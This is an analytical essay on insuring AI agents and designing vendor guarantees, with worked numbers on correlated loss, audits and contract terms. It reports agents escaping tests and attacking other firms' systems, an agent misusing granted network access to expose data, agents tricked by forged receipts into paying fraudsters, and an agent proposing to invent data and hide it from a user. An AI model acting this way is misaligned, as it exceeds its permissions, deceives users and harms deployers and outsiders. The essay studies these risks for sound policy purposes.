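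AI developers can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, about 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout assumes is the most any company can buy. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay only 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information. Losses vary so much in size that an insurer can learn very little about the next claim from the average.

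### After AI agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped controlled tests and attacked other companies' systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report first published on 27 August, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies in response, and that most insurers were clarifying the wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE said it would still cover an ordinary cyber incident that AI had caused. Beazley said customers wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies.

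AI agents are hard to fit into most cyber policies, which are written for intrusions. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent uses one of those flaws to reach private data and exposes it. Nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to be on the network. Whether the policy covers the loss may depend on how it defines a "user". CSIS reports that security chiefs are being advised to check this definition, because one that covers only employees and contractors could leave out an agent's actions.

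The shop's loss raises the same question. The fraudsters never entered its systems, and the agent paid them using access the shop had given it. An insurer could fairly call this fraud rather than hacking and say the shop should have bought crime insurance. CSIS says most firms don't carry it.

Some insurers were also discussing narrower exclusions, one for costly decisions by an agent working as designed and another for failures that hit many customers at once. CSIS sees insurers retreating more than Reuters does, partly because Verisk was drafting an exclusion for AI agents before OpenAI's disclosure. Both accounts may be right, since cyber insurers can sell AI cover as part of their main product, while general liability insurers have less reason to keep it.

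### When one flaw hits a thousand customers

Insurance works because customers usually have their accidents at different times. A flaw in a widely used model could cause them all at once, which insurers call correlated loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops that use the same refund agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $400,000 to forged receipts:

| | Each shop fails separately | All shops fail together |
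|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $4 million | $4 million |
| A typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| The worst year in a hundred | About 18 claims, or $7 million | 1,000 claims, or $400 million |

Average claims are the same for both insurers, but the second needs nearly sixty times as much money in reserve. If investors want a 5% annual return on that money, the second insurer's reserve adds about $20,000 to each shop's premium, on top of the $4,000 for average claims, while the first insurer's adds about $350. Even if only a tenth of the risk came from a shared flaw, the second insurer would still face a year with $400 million in claims once in a thousand years.

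Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a loss in which one provider's mistake becomes 1,000 or 10,000 claims. CSIS argues that AI is more prone to such losses than ordinary software, because a break-in at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, but ordinary software can also cause losses at many companies at once. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers already worry about shared systems such as Windows, and CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when one faulty update disabled computers around the world. Trout notes that the failure cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and that early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Insurers can therefore survive some correlated losses, at least when their policies limit what they owe.

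Those limits move the loss back to customers. If the insurer of the 1,000 shops pays at most $50 million for any one event, each shop receives $50,000 of its $400,000 loss. A shop that stopped checking refunds because it relied on the policy would then have neither its own checks nor full coverage.

Precautions by customers can also shrink the shared loss. If every shop had a daily limit that kept its weekend loss to $80,000, the total would fall from $400 million to $80 million. The insurer has more reason to demand the limit than any single shop has to set it, because the limit reduces the insurer's reserves as well as its claims.

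An insurer has much less influence over the flaw itself. After paying a shop, it can usually take over the shop's claim against the vendor, but the vendor's liability cap limits that claim to $60,000. The insurer recovers at most 15% of what it paid, and less if 1,000 such claims bankrupt the vendor. It could charge shops more for using a weaker agent, or insure the vendor as well, as AIUC does with ElevenLabs. To do either, it would need to know which agents are weaker.

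### What outside audits could tell an insurer

Independent audits might give insurers the knowledge they need to judge the risk of AI systems. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

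An audit of internal controls could have the same weakness as the cyber questionnaires. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing new models without finding out whether the tests catch many problems. An insurer needs results it can compare between companies, such as how often each model follows instructions hidden in a forged document.

Trout points out that the risk of AI is easier to judge than that of nuclear reactors in one respect, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and often. If an agent stopped all of the 5,000 or so simulated attacks in AIUC's certification, an insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of similar attacks would succeed. At that rate, fraudsters who sent 10,000 fraudulent receipts of the kind tested could expect at most about six refunds. But this estimate doesn't cover tricks that the testers didn't think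 of, and it may no longer hold once the vendor updates the model.

Insurers would also want to know whether firms with good audits make fewer claims. Suppose 1% of firms whose agents got a poor grade make a claim each year, compared with 0.5% of firms whose agents got a good grade. An insurer would need to track roughly 4,700 firms in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large insurer of small businesses could do that. Insurers could never do it with six developers and a catastrophe that may not happen for decades, so cover for developers would have to rely on engineers' judgement, as it does in nuclear power.

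Audits of developers could help insurers judge correlated losses, because they examine the part of the risk that many customers share and none of them can inspect. An insurer would learn little from them about a shop that uses the AI, such as whether it lets its agent send $10,000 without approval. The insurer would have to check that separately, though a daily limit on transfers is fairly easy to verify.

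The insurer must also be able to read the audit results. Developers may resist because a frank audit could become evidence in a lawsuit, which is also why cyber lawyers keep findings out of writing. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI incidents, which would give insurers data that no single audit can provide.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verifiers and speed up the development of the standards they would check against. Licensing might stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, which is a danger when developers pay for their own audits. An auditor that also insures the product, as AIUC does, loses money if it misses a serious fault, which gives it a reason to be honest. But it earns premiums only from products it approves, so it could also be tempted to lower its standards while claims are rare.

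## Contract terms that change the result

A guarantee attracts riskier work and gives the vendor a reason to make the agent safer. Its terms determine the size of both effects, and a small change in one term can remove the benefit, the danger or both.

### Riskier work first, a better agent later

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong. A deployer has 10,000 routine tasks a year, and using the agent saves $2 per task but costs $20 per error. It also has 1,000 high-stakes tasks a year, for which the agent saves $8 per task but costs $1,000 per error. These savings are after the vendor's normal fee, and the deployer's staff would make no errors on either kind of task.

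On average, errors cost 40 cents per routine task and $20 per high-stakes task. Without a guarantee, the deployer gives the agent only the routine tasks. The vendor then offers to repay every loss for a flat $4,000 a year, the annual cost of errors on those tasks. Because the fee doesn't rise with use, the deployer gives the agent the high-stakes tasks too. It gains $8 on each, but the vendor repays an average of $20, so the two firms together lose $12.

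| | Tasks automated | Savings | Losses from errors | Left for the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, 2% errors | Routine | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Full guarantee, 2% errors | All | $28,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| Full guarantee, 0.5% errors | All | $28,000 | $6,000 | $22,000 |

Under the guarantee, the vendor pays for every error, so cutting the error rate to 0.5% saves it $18,000 a year. At that rate, errors cost an average of only $5 per high-stakes task, so these tasks are worth automating. Without the guarantee, a vendor whose customers can't see the improvement would gain nothing by making it.

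Whether the guarantee helps depends on how much the improvement costs and how soon it comes. The improved agent leaves the firms $6,000 a year better off than they were without a guarantee. If the improvement cost the vendor $10,000 a year for this customer, the vendor would still make it to save $18,000, although leaving the high-stakes tasks to staff would have been cheaper. If it cost $20,000, the vendor wouldn't make it and the losses would continue. Each year of delay also costs the firms $12,000, which the better agent takes two years to earn back.

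A vendor that can't improve the agent won't keep making this offer. At a break-even fee of $24,000, the deployer would keep $4,000 instead of $16,000 and would decline. Spreading the cost evenly over all 11,000 tasks would mean charging $2.18 per task, which is more than a routine task saves.

### Limits and shared losses

The vendor can narrow the guarantee by limiting what it pays or by leaving part of each loss with the deployer. The table uses average losses. Its last column applies if the deployer responds to the better agent by automating everything:

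| Term | High-stakes tasks automated at first | Vendor pays | Vendor saves at 0.5% errors, same tasks | Vendor saves if all tasks are then automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guarantee | 1,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| At most $100 per error | 0 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| At most $700 per error | 1,000 | $18,000 | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| At most $10,000 a year | 300 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $4,000 |
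| Deployer bears 20% of each loss | 1,000 | $19,200 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Deployer bears 50% of each loss | 0 | $2,000 | $1,500 | –$1,000 |
| Deployer bears the first $500 of each loss | 0 | $0 | $0 | –$2,500 |

The $100 limit makes the deployer cautious again. It still covers routine errors in full but leaves the deployer to pay $900 of each high-stakes error, an average cost of $18 per high-stakes task against a saving of $8. The vendor then pays only for routine errors, so its financial incentive to improve falls from $18,000 to $3,000.

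If the limit per error is below $600, the deployer keeps the high-stakes tasks with staff. Just above $600, it hands all of them to the AI, and the vendor's saving jumps to about $12,000. No value of the limit both gives this vendor a strong reason to improve and keeps this deployer cautious.

A yearly limit instead lets the deployer use up whatever cover is left. Routine errors take $4,000 of the $10,000, which leaves enough for the average losses on 300 high-stakes tasks. The deployer gains $2,400 from those tasks, but the two firms together lose $3,600. If the vendor cuts errors only to 1.5%, the deployer can add another 166 high-stakes tasks before the cover runs out, and the vendor still pays $10,000. The usual cap in AI contracts, a year's fees, is a limit of this kind. EPIC Brokers' *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), an insurance broker's guide for buyers, recommends separate and higher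 caps for particular harms, which at least stops small errors from using up the cover for large ones.

Sharing each loss restores caution only if the deployer pays at least 40%. A deductible, under which the deployer pays the first part of each loss, has to reach $400 per error to do the same, which excludes every routine error from coverage. In the last two rows, the vendor pays more after improving the agent because the agent's better record attracts riskier work. The vendor would need to charge for that work to come out ahead.

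In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimated how many extra customers a guarantee must attract to pay for itself. A general platform would need 43% more customers if users bear 20% of each loss. With a $2,000 deductible and a separate limit for large losses, it would need 25.9% more. The researchers think an increase above 35% is unlikely. These figures come from assumed losses, and there are too few real claims on AI agents to test them. The researchers also assume that having users bear 20% of each loss cuts claims by exactly 20%, so the estimates include no benefit from users taking more care.

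### Pricing and conditions for each type of task

Charging separately for each type of task solves the problem that the limits couldn't. If cover costs 40 cents for a routine task and $20 for a high-stakes one, the deployer leaves the high-stakes tasks with staff. When the vendor cuts errors to 0.5%, it saves $3,000 on routine tasks. It can also cover high-stakes tasks at a cost of $5 each and charge up to $8, which earns it up to $3,000 more. At $8, the vendor gains $6,000 in total, which is what the improvement is worth to the two firms together.

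This only works if the vendor can tell the tasks apart. A deployer that labels a high-stakes task as routine gets cover worth $20 for 40 cents. The vendor can prevent this by capping the cheap cover at $100, which leaves the deployer with $900 of the loss on a mislabelled task. The vendor can then infer how much is at stake from the cover each customer chooses.

Xu, Dai and colleagues propose setting the price from the customer, the task and a record of what the agent did. In their simulated market, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. The rules that produced the simulated losses used the same information as the prices, so much of that accuracy was built into the simulation. Their finding about flat prices is more persuasive. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and left, which raised the price for those who stayed. The same would happen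 to the deployer's routine tasks at $2.18 each.

A cruder solution is to exclude the high-stakes tasks from the guarantee. This has the same effect as a $20 price while the agent has a 2% error rate, but it also keeps those tasks out after the agent has become good enough to do them. A better clause would lift the exclusion once the measured error rate falls below 0.8%, the rate at which the average loss equals the $8 saving. Xu, Dai and colleagues suggest that customers disclose the type of task, how independently the agent acts and the most it can spend. They also suggest that moving the agent to another kind of work should change or end the cover.

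Requiring human review can make high-stakes tasks worthwhile sooner. Suppose a reviewer costs $3 per task and catches 80% of errors. At a 2% error rate, the remaining errors cost $4 per high-stakes task, so the total cost is $7 and the firms together gain $1 per task. A fully covered deployer wouldn't pay for the reviewer, because the vendor would get the benefit. If the guarantee requires review, the deployer accepts because it still gains $5 per task. The vendor still saves $6,000 by cutting errors to 0.5%. Review is no longer worth its cost once the error rate falls below 0.375%, so this clause needs an end point too.

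The contract should also require the deployer to test its reviewers with planted errors. Faegre Drinker rightly advises counting the time customers spend on review when they calculate what an agent saves, since an agent that saves $8 but needs $3 of checking saves $5.

Review works best when a system picks the jobs that need it. Xu, Dai and colleagues used 1,000 records of real coding agents to simulate reviewing a job only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% and required review of 18.8% of jobs. A panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same protection intervened in 51.3%. Accurate prices alone didn't reduce those losses. The agents' actions were real, but the dollar losses were again estimates.

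### Credits, reserves and insurers

Vendors often pay in credit towards future service, which costs them less than cash. If a vendor spends 40 cents to supply a dollar of service, $4,000 of credit costs it $1,600, and cutting routine errors to 0.5% saves it $1,200 instead of $3,000. Credit is also worth less to the deployer. If the deployer's normal fees are $5,500 a year, the $24,000 it would receive under the full guarantee covers more than four years of service, and it loses any unused credit if it changes vendor. A deployer that understands this will be more careful than one promised cash.

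A cash guarantee is worth only what the vendor can pay. If a vendor promises to cover all losses but has only $10,000 to spare, the guarantee has a yearly limit of $10,000, even though the contract doesn't state one. A deployer that doesn't know this hands over all 1,000 high-stakes tasks to the AI and must bear $14,000 of the $24,000 in losses.

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose setting the money aside before the agent starts work. Two of them work for t54.ai, a company that publishes software for doing this. In their example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

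1. The user puts the agent's $2 fee into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone.
2. An underwriter, which takes on the risk for a price, charges the user 20 cents and requires the agent's provider to lock up $1.
3. The system releases the $10 and the agent makes the exchange.
4. An evaluator compares the bank's record with the agreement, and the provider receives the fee or the user gets it back.
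5. If the exchange failed in a way the policy covers, the provider can forfeit its $1 and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the limit.

They simulated 5,000 larger jobs, each of which put a user's money at risk. The figures are illustrative, with an average failure rate of 15%, but the pattern is instructive:

| Underwriter's pricing | Users who bought cover | Fall in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
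|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the expected loss | 44.6% | 61% | –1,412 |
| Twice the expected loss | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |
| Blind to every risk | 82.0% | Up to 91% | –67,483 |

In Hua and colleagues' simulation, cover spread fastest when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk, so rapid adoption can be a warning sign. In the runs that varied the price, failures fell by 12% to 23% because some providers refused to lock up money for risky jobs and those jobs didn't go ahead. The simulation fixed each provider's failure rate in advance, so it couldn't test whether having money at stake makes agents more reliable.

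Insurance adds money to back the vendor's promise, but a flat premium would remove the vendor's reason to improve the agent, just as flat fees gave fuel-tank owners no reason to buy better tanks. If the vendor must pay the first $100 of each error's cost, it saves $4,500 by cutting the error rate to 0.5% on all 11,000 tasks, and the deployer is still fully covered.

Insurance can also make a guarantee less informative. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that use AI and promise to pay for its mistakes, as a signal that their staff can still catch them. A weak firm can't afford to make such a promise. In the model, the promise separates good firms from weak ones over a range of jobs that depends on the firm's own money plus the part of the insurer's money that an audit supports. With fairly priced insurance, a firm with $1 million and a $4 million policy has $5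 million behind its promise. If the insurer's audit reveals a firm's true quality a quarter of the time, only $2 million of that helps customers judge the firm. If the insurer never checks, only the firm's own $1 million does. The result is theoretical, but it gives buyers a reason to ask what an insurer inspected as well as how much it will pay. EPIC Brokers advises buyers to set the required insurance by the worst loss they might suffer, not by the value of the contract.

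### When the vendor changes the model

The error rate both sides accepted may change during the contract, because the vendor can replace the model. Suppose it switches to a cheaper one and errors rise from 0.5% to 1%. Errors on high-stakes tasks now cost an average of $10 per task, more than automation saves, but a fully covered deployer has no reason to stop using the AI for these tasks. The vendor's payments rise from $6,000 to $12,000, so it will switch only if the cheaper model saves it more than $6,000. If the guarantee lapses when the model changes, any saving gives the vendor a reason to switch.

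Vendors have a fair concern too, since it is hard to estimate the cost of covering every future version at today's price. Xu, Dai and colleagues suggest that a major upgrade should lead to a new assessment and perhaps a new price. That is reasonable if the old cover continues until the two sides agree. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, advises vendors to state whether retraining a model resets its warranty.

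Some contracts require the vendor to correct a decline in accuracy, for instance by retraining the model within 30 days, but someone has to notice the decline first. The deployer's agent does about 917 tasks a month, so it averages 4.6 errors a month at a 0.5% error rate and 9.2 at 1%. An alarm set at nine errors a month would catch a rise from 0.5% to 1% in a given month slightly more than half the time, and would go off falsely about once every two years. Monitoring only high-stakes tasks would give almost no warning, since they produce less than one error a month at either rate.

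### Losses that fall on outsiders

The guarantee can also look successful because its accounts omit outsiders' losses. Suppose each high-stakes error costs an outsider $800, in addition to the $1,000 it costs the deployer. Outsiders lost nothing before the guarantee, but the improved agent makes five such errors a year, so they now lose $4,000, while the two firms gain $3,000 from automating those tasks.

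If the vendor also had to pay outsiders, covering a high-stakes task would cost $9 at a 0.5% error rate. A deployer charged by type of task would leave these tasks with staff until the error rate fell below about 0.44%. EPIC Brokers recommends that the vendor's indemnity cover outsiders' claims over what an agent does on its own. But an indemnity only pays claims that outsiders bring, and someone who doesn't know that an AI system caused the harm won't bring one. Hua and colleagues add that some harms, including damage to privacy or reputation, are hard to write into any guarantee because they have no agreed price.

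### Deciding that a task has failed

All these calculations assume that both firms know which tasks went wrong. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for standard financial contracts for AI services, points out that a contract can state a quality requirement without specifying how to verify it.

An AI agent's own report of what it did is weak evidence. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), OpenAI saw an agent in training propose to invent missing data and hide this from the user. The paper suggests that the vendor make specific promises about what its agent won't do and lock up a reserve to back them. The agent signs each action and sends the user a copy, and a shared ledger stores a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes. A user who spots a broken promise can file a challenge, and if a check confirms it, a program pays the user from the reserve.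 This is much better than relying on a company's goodwill, but it suits promises such as "never delete a database" better than promises about quality.

If checking a routine task costs $1, checking every one would cost the deployer $10,000 a year and find $4,000 of losses. If a free automatic test marks 10% of the tasks as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors, checking only those would cost $1,000 and find $3,200 of losses.

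Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, worked out how to write contracts with this kind of second check. They consider a customer who can't see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. In their first test, the provider could choose among three OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. The free first check was the length of the answer:

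| Answer | Second check | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 250 characters | None | 3 cents |
| Shorter | Comparison with an answer from GPT-4 | 47 cents if it is better, otherwise nothing |

These payments make GPT-4o the most profitable choice for the provider. If a good answer is worth $2, the customer keeps $1.00 on average after paying for the answer and the checks, 14% more than under the best contract without a conditional check. The contract calls for inspecting short answers because GPT-4o happened to write fewer long ones than the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The provider in the test could only choose a model, but a real provider could also tell a cheap model to be brief, so the first check should be hard to fake.

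The second test used software repairs, where the customer can run a few tests and then decide whether to run a larger set. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer run the larger set only if the code passed all the first tests. When tests cost more, the customer ran the larger set only if the code failed all the first tests, and when they cost even more, the customer didn't run it at all.

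### Paying for results

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues for paying AI providers by result, partly because a provider that charges a subscription can save money by lowering quality. It cites Amazon guidance that suggests charging one price for each candidate an AI recruiter screens successfully and another for each hire.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that paying by result can lead a provider to use a weaker model when customers can leave at any time. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it chooses the model that reaches a success at the lowest cost. In the paper's benchmark figures for two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at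 a cost of 8.05. One success therefore costs about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, so the provider uses Sonnet.

A contract that pays only if every task succeeds fails when the customer leaves after the first failure. The customer then never pays, so the provider uses the cheaper model. Velasevic and colleagues propose basing payment on a running score that compares how likely the results so far would be from the good model and from the cheap one. This gives the provider a reason to use the good model whenever the customer leaves, but it requires a larger budget when the two models are harder to tell apart.

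In the worked example, the agent with a 0.5% error rate is only 1.5% more likely to give a correct result than the one with a 2% error rate, but the worse agent is four times as likely to make an error. Errors therefore provide nearly all the information about which agent is better, so a contract that pays for successes and ignores the cost of errors misses most of it.

Results-based pay can also make people give up too early. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play employees who supervise an AI agent. They told some models to keep the agent working and others to get correct results at the lowest cost. On software repairs, the second group used less than half as much computing as the first and succeeded almost as often overall (48.2% against 48.8%). On the hardest repairs, the second group succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for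 the first.

They propose paying for verified results and fining the employee who approves faulty work. In simulation the fine led to far fewer faulty deliveries but also fewer correct ones. Their rule for setting it applies equally to a vendor:

**chance of detection × fine = damage**

If the deployer checks one high-stakes task in ten, the vendor must owe $10,000 for each $1,000 error the deployer finds to have the same incentive to take care as if every error were caught. This rule assumes that the employee or vendor can pay and that a court would make them.

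### Payments that courts may refuse to enforce

American courts generally enforce damages that the parties agreed in advance if the sum is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, especially when the loss is hard to prove. They treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, so the customer has to prove its actual loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had not lost £85, because the charge served the legitimate purpose of keeping spaces available.

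A $10,000 payment for a $1,000 error is therefore risky. The deployer could argue that it also covers nine errors that nobody found, but the vendor would reply that it is ten times the loss in the only case before the court. Finding more of the errors is safer. If the deployer's checks find 80% of routine errors, the payment needs to be only $25 for each $20 loss, which is much easier to defend.

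A contract can also often avoid England's penalty rule by setting a lower price for a poor result, because the rule applies only to sums that a breach triggers, though courts look at the substance of the arrangement as well as its wording. But the most the vendor can lose this way is the price, and no buyer would pay $1,000 for a task that saves $8.

### When a guarantee counts as insurance

Large guarantees face a second legal limit, because a firm generally needs a licence to sell insurance. In the United States, state law decides where a warranty ends and insurance begins, and Selarnick and Hoffnagle call AI guarantees something of a grey area. Courts and regulators ask whether the promise is incidental to selling something else and how much control the seller has over the risk. Selarnick and Hoffnagle therefore advise vendors to:

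- include the cost of the guarantee in the product's price, because regulators pay more attention to separate fees
- keep the limits close to the price of the product
- exclude events outside the vendor's control
- avoid marketing the guarantee as a major new offering

This is sensible advice for avoiding a regulator, but some of it would weaken the guarantee in the worked example. A limit close to the price of a task would cover only part of a $20 error and almost none of a $1,000 one, so the vendor would have little reason to improve. A guarantee that the vendor can't advertise also loses much of its value as a signal of quality. Excluding events outside the vendor's control does less harm, since the vendor can't prevent them, but the vendor and customer may disagree about whether a forged receipt is one of them.

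A vendor can still price by type of task if it charges more for high-stakes work and includes the guarantee in that price, instead of selling the guarantee as an extra. It can then promise to repay routine errors in full, which looks like an ordinary warranty. For the $1,000 losses, it can bring in a licensed insurer and pay the first part of each loss itself.
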